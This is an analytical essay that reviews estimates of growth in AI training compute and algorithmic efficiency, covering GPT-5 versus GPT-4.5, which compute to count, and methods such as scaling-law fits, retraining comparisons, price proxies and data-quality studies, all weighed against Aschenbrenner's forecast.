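Three OOMs looks much less likely. Training with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would occupy all of Colossus 2 for nearly 13 months, unless the developer trained at lower numerical precision or spread the run across several sites. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which would be just too late for this forecast.

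### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

The largest training run used to produce the best model. Each new GPT generation took roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before and was more capable. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer.

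OpenAI tried a much larger run with GPT-4.5. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that OpenAI was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to train the model across several clusters because no single one was large enough. OpenAI released it in early 2025. GPT-5 came out that August and was better at many useful tasks, including coding, but very likely used less training compute.

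Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to advances in post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. They then found much better ways to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason through problems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely.

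Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI says the tenfold saving is a rough estimate and varies between benchmarks.

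OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 or a larger model. But post-training a large model takes more time and more compute for experiments, and it needs good training tasks, which were still in short supply. Competitors were also catching up, and Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore chose a smaller model and gave it as much of the new training as it could. Epoch AI inferred this from outside the company, but it fits what other developers were doing. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

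In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than 3 times its training compute (less than 0.5 OOM), according to Epoch AI, while the largest known run grew by 1.4 OOMs. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than smaller competitors.

A count based on the largest run therefore overstates the compute used by many of the best models of 2025 by up to a factor of ten. Aschenbrenner's argument links compute to capability, and to test that link we need to know how much compute was used to train the models whose abilities we are measuring. The largest run is a better guide to what developers can afford.

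Epoch AI expected the gap to be temporary. Post-training started as such a small share of compute that it could grow quickly without much effect on the total. But one estimate had it growing tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would soon use as much compute as pre-training. Any further growth would then require much more total compute. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest run suggests that the prediction was right, and *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets" on both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

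### Which compute counts

When pre-training took 99% of training compute, counting the rest made little difference to an analyst's total. It matters more now that reinforcement learning takes a larger share. According to Epoch AI, the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, one of the first openly published reasoning models, took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model.

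The compute used for reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate. The model has to generate its attempts before the developer can train on them, so applying 6ND to the training text alone leaves out the compute used to generate them. Generating text also usually uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does, so a hardware-based estimate that assumes normal pre-training utilisation would be too high.

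Epoch AI faced an early version of this problem with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from DeepMind that used most of their training compute to simulate games. Epoch AI leaves both out of its trend for leading models because including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Leaving them out was reasonable when such systems were exceptions, but most leading language models now also learn from their own attempts.

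Developers also use compute to make training material. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic text with a stronger model took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget, although Epoch AI considers this an extreme case. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one's predictions. Counting only the small model's training compute then understates the total. Reinforcement learning often needs a separate reward model to score the attempts, which also takes compute.

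An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. A laboratory uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model that it never releases. It then uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate text with that model for training a smaller one. It pre-trains the smaller model with 10²⁶ FLOP and uses another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning.

| What the count includes | Total FLOP | OOMs above GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
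| Pre-training of the small model | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 |
| Adding its reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 |
| Adding the synthetic text | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 |
| Adding the training of the large model | 7.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 |

Epoch AI's totals match the second row, since they include pre-training and post-training but not synthetic data. The European Union's AI Act also counts synthetic data, as the third row does. The fourth row includes everything that went into the small model, but if the laboratory used the large model to train five small ones, adding the large model's full training compute to each would count it five times. Any of these rules could work for counting OOMs, as long as the analyst applies the same one to GPT-4 and to later models.

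None of them includes the experiments that come before a final training run, which usually cost more than the run itself. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to the final runs of released models. They used share-sale documents to estimate the same share for two smaller Chinese companies, at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. These are shares of spending. The shares of FLOP are probably higher, since experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

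A developer's total compute can therefore grow at a very different rate from its largest run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final run was smaller. More recently, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives growth in total compute spending of 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Total spending also covers the cost of running models for customers, so we can't infer the size of the next training run from it. If final runs still take only about a tenth of research compute, a company could make its next one several times larger by running fewer experiments, without buying more chips.

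## Measuring algorithmic efficiency: methods and estimates

Algorithmic efficiency is even harder to estimate than physical compute, because developers rarely train an old method with enough compute to match a new one. Aschenbrenner assumed that efficiency improves by 0.5 OOM a year, or about 3.2x. Published central estimates range from 1.7x to 20x a year, or 0.23 to 1.3 OOMs. Over four years, the lowest estimate would add about 1 OOM and the highest more than 5. Much of this spread comes from differences in how researchers compare old and new methods.

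### Retraining models to an old score

The most direct method is to pick an old result and measure how much compute later methods need to reproduce it. Hernandez and Brown picked AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that revived interest in neural networks. They tested models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. Their copy of AlexNet scored 79.1%.

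They then took public code for later models, trained each one until it reached the same score, and calculated

compute = FLOP per image × images per pass × passes needed

EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, was the most efficient model tested. It matched AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute because it needed 22 times fewer full passes through the training images and half as much computation per pass. Over seven years, this is an efficiency gain of 1.7x (0.23 OOM) a year, meaning the compute needed halved about every 16 months.

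This method measures both accuracy and compute, so it doesn't require guessing what hardware a company used or how performance depends on scale. But the result still depends on choices about training. For every model except AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden drops. This often made the later models look 2 to 4 times as efficient, although it hardly changed their final accuracy. They also found that AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30x instead of 44x. Over seven years, that lowers the yearly rate only from 1.7x to 1.6x.

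The choice of score can matter more. An old method can reach an easy score with a little extra compute, so newer methods save little. It might need far more compute to reach a hard score, which makes the saving look enormous. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculate that Hernandez and Brown's rate could vary by around a factor of ten depending on the score. Hernandez and Brown report one harder target for ImageNet, the accuracy of a 2015 model called ResNet-50. It gave almost the same rate as AlexNet's accuracy, with the compute needed halving every 17 months. That is reassuring, but two targets don't cover the whole range of scores.

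Other tasks showed faster gains. According to OpenAI, a Transformer surpassed an older translation system three years later with 61 times less training compute, a gain of 3.9x a year. The Go program AlphaZero needed 8 times less compute than its predecessor from a year earlier. The training efficiency of OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 improved 5x in three months, which would be 625x if it continued for a year. Three months is too short to establish a trend, and the same problem arises whenever researchers turn a short comparison into a yearly rate.

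Outsiders can't repeat this experiment with GPT-4, because they have neither its code nor the money to train many models of that size. For language models, most researchers have instead relied on published results and statistics.

### Adding time to a scaling law

If we collect results from many models of different sizes and dates, we can try to separate the effect of more resources from the effect of later methods. Ho and colleagues did this for language models. They started from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had used, which treats model size and training text separately:

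L = c + p/Nᵅ + q/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and c is the irreducible loss. The first fraction is the extra loss from limited model size, and the second is the extra loss from limited training text. The other letters are constants.

To add progress over time, they treat a later model as if it were larger, and had more training text, than it really did:

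L = c + p/(N·exp(g·t))ᵅ + q/(D·exp(h·t))ᵝ

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, g is the yearly growth rate of effective model size, and h is the yearly growth rate of effective data. The expression exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

The fit finds α by comparing models of different sizes. By comparing models of different dates, it also finds how quickly the first fraction shrinks when N stays the same, and this rate equals α × g. Dividing by α gives g. The same steps with β give h. Because compute is about 6ND, the growth rate of effective compute is g + h, and

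Doubling time in years = ln(2) / (g + h)

Suppose α and β are both 0.1 and each fraction shrinks at a rate of 0.05 a year. Then g and h are both 0.5, so effective compute grows by exp(g + h) = exp(1), or 2.7x a year, and doubles every 8.3 months. If α and β were 0.08 instead, the same shrinkage would imply growth of 3.5x a year. A small error in estimating how much scale matters therefore produces a larger error in the estimated rate of progress.

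Ho and colleagues collected over 400 models, but only 231, from 2012 to 2023, had all the information the formula needs. They measured performance by how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and from an older collection called Penn Treebank. To stop a few papers with many similar models from dominating the result, they used at most three models per paper. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by checking how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The version they chose omits c because they couldn't estimate it reliably from their data, but including it made little difference to the doubling time.

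"Algorithmic progress in language models" (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that algorithmic progress doubles effective compute every 8.4 months, which is 2.7x or 0.43 OOM a year. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3x to 1.8x a year. Epoch AI reports that a later recalculation with updated data kept the central estimate at about 3x a year but widened the interval to between 1.5x and 64x. Versions of the paper's scaling law that let better methods change the exponents α and β predicted almost as well as the chosen version, so the data don't settle whether efficiency gains are the same at every scale.

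Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier applied the same idea to ImageNet. Their formula predicts accuracy from effective compute and effective data. They took each model's score from its original paper, since people who rerun old models may benefit from later software without realising it. They found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halves every nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months), a gain of 2.5x or 0.40 OOM a year.

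Nine months is much shorter than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found on the same benchmark. Part of the reason may be that Hernandez and Brown used a 2012 score as their target, which is fairly easy to match, while Erdil and Besiroglu used scores from across the field. Erdil and Besiroglu's interval includes 16 months, so the two results are compatible.

### Tracking the least compute at each level

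Another approach, which doesn't require a scaling law, is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and track how the lowest training compute among them falls over time. The rate of this decline is the rate of algorithmic progress.

Aaron Scher used this approach in a 2025 analysis, which Epoch AI summarises. His median estimate was 16x a year, or 1.2 OOMs. After considering other evidence, he guessed 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

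*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a similar estimate. The paper combines 1,324 benchmark scores into a single capability score for each of 179 models, and divides the scale into overlapping ranges 0.3 units wide. For each range, it identifies the first model with known training compute, then the later models that set new records for using less. It fits a line wherever at least three models set such records. The ten ranges gave rates of efficiency improvement from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x.

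Estimates varied widely between neighbouring score ranges. Models scoring between 0.9 and 1.2 gave 3x a year, while those between 1.2 and 1.5 gave 400x. A real difference in the pace of research is unlikely to explain this. One problem is that models in the same range can differ by up to 0.3 units, which is worth about six times as much training compute by the paper's main conversion. A slightly weaker model released soon after a stronger one can therefore look like a breakthrough in efficiency.

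The paper gives the extreme example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If we treat this as one month of progress, algorithmic efficiency would grow by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, per year. But OpenAI didn't make all of this progress in that month. The two companies used different methods and allocated their compute differently, and their release dates happened to be close.

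We can also hold compute constant and measure how capability changes. The paper does this at 19 levels of compute and finds capability gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. This range is still wide, but much narrower than 2x to 400x, partly because converting capability into compute magnifies differences.

Epoch AI similarly compares two OpenAI models. The open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models, Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improved by 2x to 5x a year. The comparison covers several years, so small differences in timing matter less, but it depends on one pair of models and one benchmark.

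### Why one dataset gives 3x, 6x and 20x

The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the same capability scores in a different way. It assumes that a model's score S depends on its training compute C as follows:

S = k·ln(C) + b

The constant k is how much capability a given increase in compute buys, and b is the quality of the model's methods. The calculation has three steps:

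1. Estimate k from models that share a training recipe, so that only compute differs. The paper uses three families of Meta's open models (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models in each, and gets an average of 0.168.
2. Use this k to calculate b for every leading model, and measure how fast b rises. The answer is 0.297 a year.
3. Convert the rise in b into a saving in compute, exp(0.297 / 0.168), which is about 6x a year.

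Taken separately, the three families give 5x, 4x and 20x, and the full uncertainty range is 1x to 50x. The central estimate rises to 9x if the paper tracks the models with the best methods for their compute instead of the most capable models.

Other ways of estimating k can raise or lower the estimated efficiency gain. Fitting k to all models at once gives a k of 0.22 and a gain of 2.7x or 3.5x a year, depending on which leading models the paper tracks. Ordinary least squares, a standard way of fitting a line to data, estimates the effects of compute and time together. It gives a gain of 20x a year, which implies a k of about 0.12.

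The paper finds that the best models gain about 0.55 units of capability a year. In a simplified calculation that assumes their training compute grows 5x a year, k determines how much of that gain comes from compute, and the rest must come from better methods.

| k | Gain from 5x compute | Gain left for better methods | Implied efficiency gain | Paper's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (all models) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 2.4x a year | 2.7x–3.5x |
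| 0.168 (average of families) | 0.27 | 0.28 | 5.3x a year | 6x |
| 0.12 (LLaMA 3.1) | 0.19 | 0.36 | 20x a year | 20x |

A lower k leaves more progress to be explained by better methods and makes each unit of that progress equivalent to more compute. With the same benchmark scores, reducing k by less than half therefore raises the estimated efficiency gain about eightfold.

None of the three values of k is clearly right. Models with more compute also tend to be newer and to use better methods. If we fit k to all models, the fit attributes some of the improvement in methods to compute, which makes k too high and the estimated efficiency gain too low. Using model families avoids this but leaves only 12 models, and the low value for LLaMA 3.1 remains unexplained in the paper. Ordinary least squares has trouble separating the effect of compute from that of time because the two rose together, so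 the data contain few recent models with little compute or old models with a lot.

The family-based estimate of 6x is the most reasonable central value because it comes from comparing models that differ mainly in compute. But it's a weak basis for choosing between, say, 4x and 10x.

### Falling prices as a proxy

Companies keep their training compute secret but publish what they charge customers, so some analysts look at prices instead. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* estimates how much the cost of scoring about 50% on MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, fell in less than two years. The calculation starts with Minerva, a Google model that reached this score by answering each question 64 times and taking the most common answer. Aschenbrenner estimates that GPT-4 could do as well for a twentieth of the cost. Gemini 1.5 Flash later cost 57 to 85 times less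 per token than GPT-4 had, which he reduces to 30 times in case Flash used more tokens per problem. Multiplying 20 by 30 gives a 600-fold fall in cost, or 2.8 OOMs.

This is far faster than 0.5 OOM a year, but it measures the cost of inference (running a trained model). Some of the saving came from no longer needing 64 answers, which GPT-4 may have achieved partly through a larger training run. Aschenbrenner warns that inference savings may not correspond to training savings and uses the example only to show that large gains are possible.

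He also tries to infer training efficiency from the prices of GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 at release, and $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4. By Hoffmann's rule, a model's parameter count should grow by half as many OOMs as effective compute. The cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its parameter count, so the price should also have risen by half as many OOMs. Since it barely changed, he infers that better methods cancelled the increase and contributed about half of the growth in effective compute.

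If so, they contributed as much as physical compute, which by his figures grew by 1.5 to 2 OOMs between the two models. That would put efficiency in the upper half of his range of 1 to 2 OOMs. But a price also reflects the seller's profit margin and chips, and both could easily have changed in three years. He calls the calculation naive and oversimplified, and it doesn't add much to the evidence from training.

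A later study by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), reported in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), measured the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After removing hardware improvements of about 1.3x a year, they found that better methods cut the cost by 3.2x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x. The rate depended strongly on the chosen score, and the data covered few models over a short period.

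A gain of 3.2x a year is almost exactly 0.5 OOM, but the agreement may be partly a coincidence. A developer can train a small model on much more text than would be efficient if only training compute mattered. The model then takes less compute to run but more to train. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute by one OOM this way takes one to two extra OOMs of training compute. Customers would see a tenfold saving even though training took 10 to 100 times as much compute.

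If a developer finds a way to train the same model in half as many steps, training compute halves, but the finished model takes just as much compute to run. A method that achieves the same performance with fewer parameters reduces both training and inference compute. One example is ShuffleNet, an efficient image model. According to OpenAI, it matched AlexNet's performance with 18 times less inference compute after five years, close to the rate of improvement in training. But its designers were trying to make a small model, so we can't assume that the two rates match for language models.

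### Where the noise comes from

All the estimates for recent language models depend on a small number of training runs with known or estimated compute. Epoch AI's best estimates of compute may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, so the ratio of two such estimates could be off by a factor of 9. A true saving of 3x could look like a saving of 27x, or like an increase in the compute needed. An error of that size would change the yearly rate by a factor of 9 if the models came out one year apart, but by a factor of only 1.25 if they came out ten years apart.

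Long comparisons are therefore much more reliable, but few measures of capability stay informative for that long. Recent benchmarks tend to saturate within a year or two, with the best models scoring so highly that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Loss on ordinary text stays informative for longer, which is why Ho and colleagues could cover 11 years, but it doesn't directly measure how useful a model is. A combined score such as the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* joins short series into a longer one, but it treats capability as a single number.

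Developers may also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes efficiency appear to improve faster than it does for other tasks. Anson Ho, lead author on two of the papers above, argues in Epoch AI's newsletter that this should make us only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because newer models also get better at other tasks.

A more basic problem is that most of these methods measure how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached. Counting OOMs requires an estimate of how much algorithmic progress improves the next leading model. OpenAI describes progress as a cycle in which a new capability first takes a great deal of compute and later takes much less. A developer who follows has advantages that the leader didn't have, such as knowing that the result is possible, and may be able to train its model on the output of the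 leader's larger one. Ho points out that training on such output can greatly reduce the compute needed for an existing capability without letting the developer go beyond it with the same compute.

Measuring the compute needed to match an older result can also understate progress. Hernandez and Brown's 44x figure is the reduction in compute needed to match AlexNet's performance. It excludes the advances that made AlexNet possible, as well as anything 2019 models could do that a larger AlexNet couldn't. They thought new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the reduction they measured.

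### The estimates together

Two estimates from 2026 are attempts to combine the evidence. In one, a newsletter post, Ho guesses that efficiency improves by about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. His guess covers all training compute, including post-training. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from day to day.

Tadepalli gets a pooled rate of 0.92 log points (units of natural logarithm) a year, which is exp(0.92), or 2.5x a year. Half the weight goes to the study of inference prices, because Tadepalli's model of whether AI progress could sustain itself requires the cost of running AI systems. The other half is split equally among an estimate for images, a scaling-law estimate for language, and an estimate of gains that don't depend on scale, which is only about 1.1x a year. Without the price study, the pooled rate would be 1.9x a year. The pool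 also leaves out the high estimates from capability scores, so it doesn't summarize all the evidence on training, and it contradicts Ho's guess less directly than it appears to.

The table also includes Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), who estimated efficiency from the length of tasks that models can complete. Tadepalli reports their rate as 1.27 log points a year, or about 3.6x.

| Source | Method | Period | Rate per year | OOMs per year | Interval for the yearly rate |
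|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Retraining to AlexNet's score | 2012–2019 | 1.7x | 0.23 | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Scaling law with time, images | 2012–2021 | 2.5x | 0.40 | 1.4x–8x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Scaling law with time, language | 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 0.43 | 1.8x–6.3x (95%); later 1.5x–64x |
| Scher | Least compute at each level, median | To 2025 | 16x | 1.20 | None given |
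| Scher | Overall guess | To 2025 | 20x | 1.30 | 2x–200x (80%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Least compute at each level, median | To 2025 | 10x | 1.00 | 2x–400x (range of results) |
| Same paper | Capability score, k from families | To 2025 | 6x | 0.78 | 1x–50x (range across families) |
| Same paper | As above, tracking the best methods | To 2025 | 9x | 0.95 | 3x–40x (range across families) |
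| Same paper | Capability score, k from all models | To 2025 | 2.7x–3.5x | 0.43–0.54 | 1.1x–6.5x and 2.6x–4.8x (95%) |
| Same paper | Ordinary least squares | To 2025 | 20x | 1.30 | 7x–40x (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Model of task length | To 2025 | 3.6x | 0.55 | 2x–37x (95%) |
| Epoch AI | GPT-3 compared with gpt-oss-20b | 2020–2025 | 2x–5x | 0.30–0.70 | None given |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Inference prices, without hardware gains | To 2025 | 3.2x | 0.51 | 1.5x–6.8x (90%) |
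| Tadepalli | Weighted average, half from prices | 2012–2025 | 2.5x | 0.40 | 1.5x–7.5x |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | Judgement from all the evidence | As of 2026 | 10x | 1.00 | 2x–50x (80%) |

The 15 estimates in the table are not independent, because five use the same set of capability scores and the two combined estimates draw on other rows. Averaging them all would give too much weight to whichever dataset researchers had analysed in the most ways.

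### How 0.5 OOM a year now stands

*Situational Awareness* bases its figure of 0.5 OOM a year on Erdil and Besiroglu for images and Ho and colleagues for language. Their central estimates are 0.40 and 0.43 OOM a year, which Aschenbrenner rounded up. At those rates, efficiency would grow by 1.6 to 1.7 OOMs over the four years he describes, rather than 2, and by 1.9 to 2.1 OOMs over the 4.8 years from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027. His best guess of 2 OOMs is therefore a fair reading of the research he had.

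The estimates published since then mostly point to faster progress. Among those in the table that measure training, only the 2.7x version of the capability-score estimate has a central value clearly below 0.5 OOM (3.2x) a year. But nearly all the intervals include that rate. The exception is ordinary least squares, one of the less trustworthy methods. The newer evidence therefore suggests that 0.5 was probably somewhat low, but doesn't rule it out.

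The estimates also aren't fully comparable, because Aschenbrenner counts post-training as unhobbling, while Ho's 10x includes it and most of the estimates from capability scores include some of it. Part of the difference between 0.5 and 1 OOM a year may therefore be progress that Aschenbrenner expected but counted as unhobbling. Ho also thinks progress may have sped up with the recent growth of post-training, in which case the older estimates could have been right for the period they covered.

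The range of 1 to 3 OOMs by the end of 2027 looks too narrow. Over 4.8 years, Tadepalli's pooled rate gives 1.9 OOMs and Ho's guess gives 4.8, a difference of about 800x in effective compute. Ho's 80% interval runs from 1.4 to 8.2 OOMs. Even if we consider only base models and discount the highest estimates, an efficiency gain of more than 3 OOMs is quite possible. We also can't yet check the forecast against the leading models of 2026, because outsiders don't know their training compute well enough.

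## What the efficiency estimates pick up: data, scale and differences between developers

An efficiency gain of 10x a year compounds to a millionfold gain in six years. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, whose own best guess is 10x, examines this figure by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released almost six years later, in 2024. Both are Transformers. DeepSeek-V3 is also a mixture of experts and uses newer versions of several components, but it's hard to see how those changes could cut training compute by a factor of a million. At the 2.7x a year that Ho and colleagues estimated, the six-year gain would be about 390x, which is easier to believe but still large for two such similar designs.

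The estimates may therefore reflect more than new algorithms. Some methods save more compute in larger training runs, so growth in compute can look like growth in efficiency. Training data has also improved. Some developers are much better than others at turning compute into capability, which can distort a trend fitted to models from many companies.

### Rerunning the old methods

Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the efficiency gains of 2012 to 2023 to particular inventions. The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that these gains total about 22,000x. In ablation experiments on a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, Gundlach's team replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

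| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) | 1.87x |
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
| Newer way of representing the order of tokens | 1.44x |
| Newer activation function (a simple operation inside each layer) | 1.17x |
| Newer schedule for the learning rate | Less than 1.05x |

The gains were even smaller in combination. The researchers reversed four changes at once, kept the optimiser the same, and measured a difference of only 1.33x, compared with the 3.43x they expected from multiplying the separate results. An old component may fit badly into an otherwise modern model, which would make its replacement look more valuable than it was.

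Adding published estimates for other innovations, including about 2x for mixture of experts, still kept the total under 100x, leaving a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

They found most of the missing gain by comparing designs at several scales. The leading design before the Transformer was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

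The fitted scaling laws show why the advantage grows. Above the irreducible loss, the LSTM's loss falls in proportion to C to the power −0.067, and the Transformer's in proportion to C to the power −0.093. If we set the two losses equal and solve for the LSTM's compute, the efficiency gain is

f = constant × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ constant × C^0.39

where C is the Transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in C multiplies the gain by 10 to the power 0.39, or about 2.4. Starting from 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP, eight more OOMs bring it to about 8,000x at 10²³ FLOP. Including mixture of experts doubles this to 16,000x.

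The other important change was the switch from Kaplan's advice on model size to Hoffmann's. Kaplan's advice worked fairly well for small models but wasted a growing share of compute as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the switch increased compute efficiency nearly 10x at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the 2x to 4x that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

Scale-dependent innovations are methods whose efficiency gain grows with the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues follow the typical growth in training compute up to 2023 and account for a total gain of 6,930x. The two scale-dependent changes contribute a factor of 2,700, or about 89% of the total when measured in orders of magnitude. A later revision of the paper lowers the total to 3,360x and the share to 88%. The two totals are smaller than 22,000x by factors of about 3 and 7, and the gap could come from better data and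 from innovations that they didn't test.

### How compute growth can look like better methods

On the graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, a scale-dependent innovation makes the line steeper instead of only shifting it left. The horizontal gap between the old and new lines is therefore small for small training runs and widens as capability increases.

Suppose a developer adopts the new method once and then trains a larger model every year without changing anything else. Each model sits higher on the steep line than the previous one, and therefore further from the old line. An analyst who assumes the lines are parallel will conclude that methods are improving every year.

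Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose Transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times at the scale of 2025. If developers switched in 2018 and then only enlarged their models, a trend over time would show a further 10x gain by 2025, or about 1.4x a year, although nobody had improved the algorithm.

The apparent rate also depends on which older method we choose as a reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in compute, which grows exponentially. The efficiency gain of these models rises by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2x when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

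### How far the scaling evidence reaches

The evidence for a steeper line comes from very small models. As Epoch AI points out, the experiments went up to only about 10¹⁸ FLOP for Transformers and 10¹⁷ for LSTMs. Reaching 10²³ FLOP requires extrapolating by at least five OOMs, so small errors in the exponents have large effects. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, their total of 3,360x fell to 485x or rose to 35,860x.

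The LSTM might also have done better with more tuning. Researchers spent years learning to scale up Transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, which were already out of fashion. Earlier studies disagree about whether a model's design affects the exponent. One study of speech models also found a steeper line for Transformers, while another found little difference between Transformers and models that included some LSTM parts.

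Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested several changes to the Transformer. They divided the methods into compute-independent ones, which should help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which should help mainly in large runs. They trained small GPT-2-style models of two sizes for 50,000 steps and compared each modified model with an unmodified one of the same size. A result below 1 in this comparison means that the method wasted compute.

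| Method | Expected to depend on compute? | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | No | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | No | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Both, plus a faster way of running attention | No | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | Yes | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Yes | 0.52x | 0.96x |

The last two methods simplify attention, the mechanism that lets a Transformer relate tokens to one another. They did much better in the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues predicted, but still didn't beat the unmodified version. The supposedly independent methods did worse in the larger model, so their gains weren't constant either.

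The experiment compared two model sizes that differ by about a factor of two, which can't establish a trend. One result is also inconsistent with the paper's method. The larger model with sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified one in the same number of steps, so its gain should be above 1, not the reported 0.96. The experiment is a reason to doubt that gains stay constant, but it doesn't show how they change in a leading model.

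Recent progress is also hard to explain by scale dependence. Ho notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and a method that helps only in larger runs can't explain that improvement.

### Better training data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should separate data from algorithms. He says Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) have practically identical architectures and training setups, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on web pages with little filtering, while Qwen3's data included large amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions generated to train it.

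Developers have improved their data by filtering out low-quality pages, choosing a better mixture of sources, and using existing models to write synthetic data. They also pay experts to write questions and worked answers. Millidge estimates that two of the companies supplying this kind of data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

He compares the result to preparing a child for an exam from birth. The child will do very well on similar questions without having seen the exact ones or being more gifted than anyone else. This suggests that some of the gain is specific to the skills developers choose to teach and test.

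Millidge describes his evidence as "just vibes", and his main comparison doesn't isolate data quality because Qwen3's training set was also larger, which adds physical compute. To settle the question, he suggests training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same amount of compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose a public model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models using different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while moving from the 2019 recipe (GPT-2) to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

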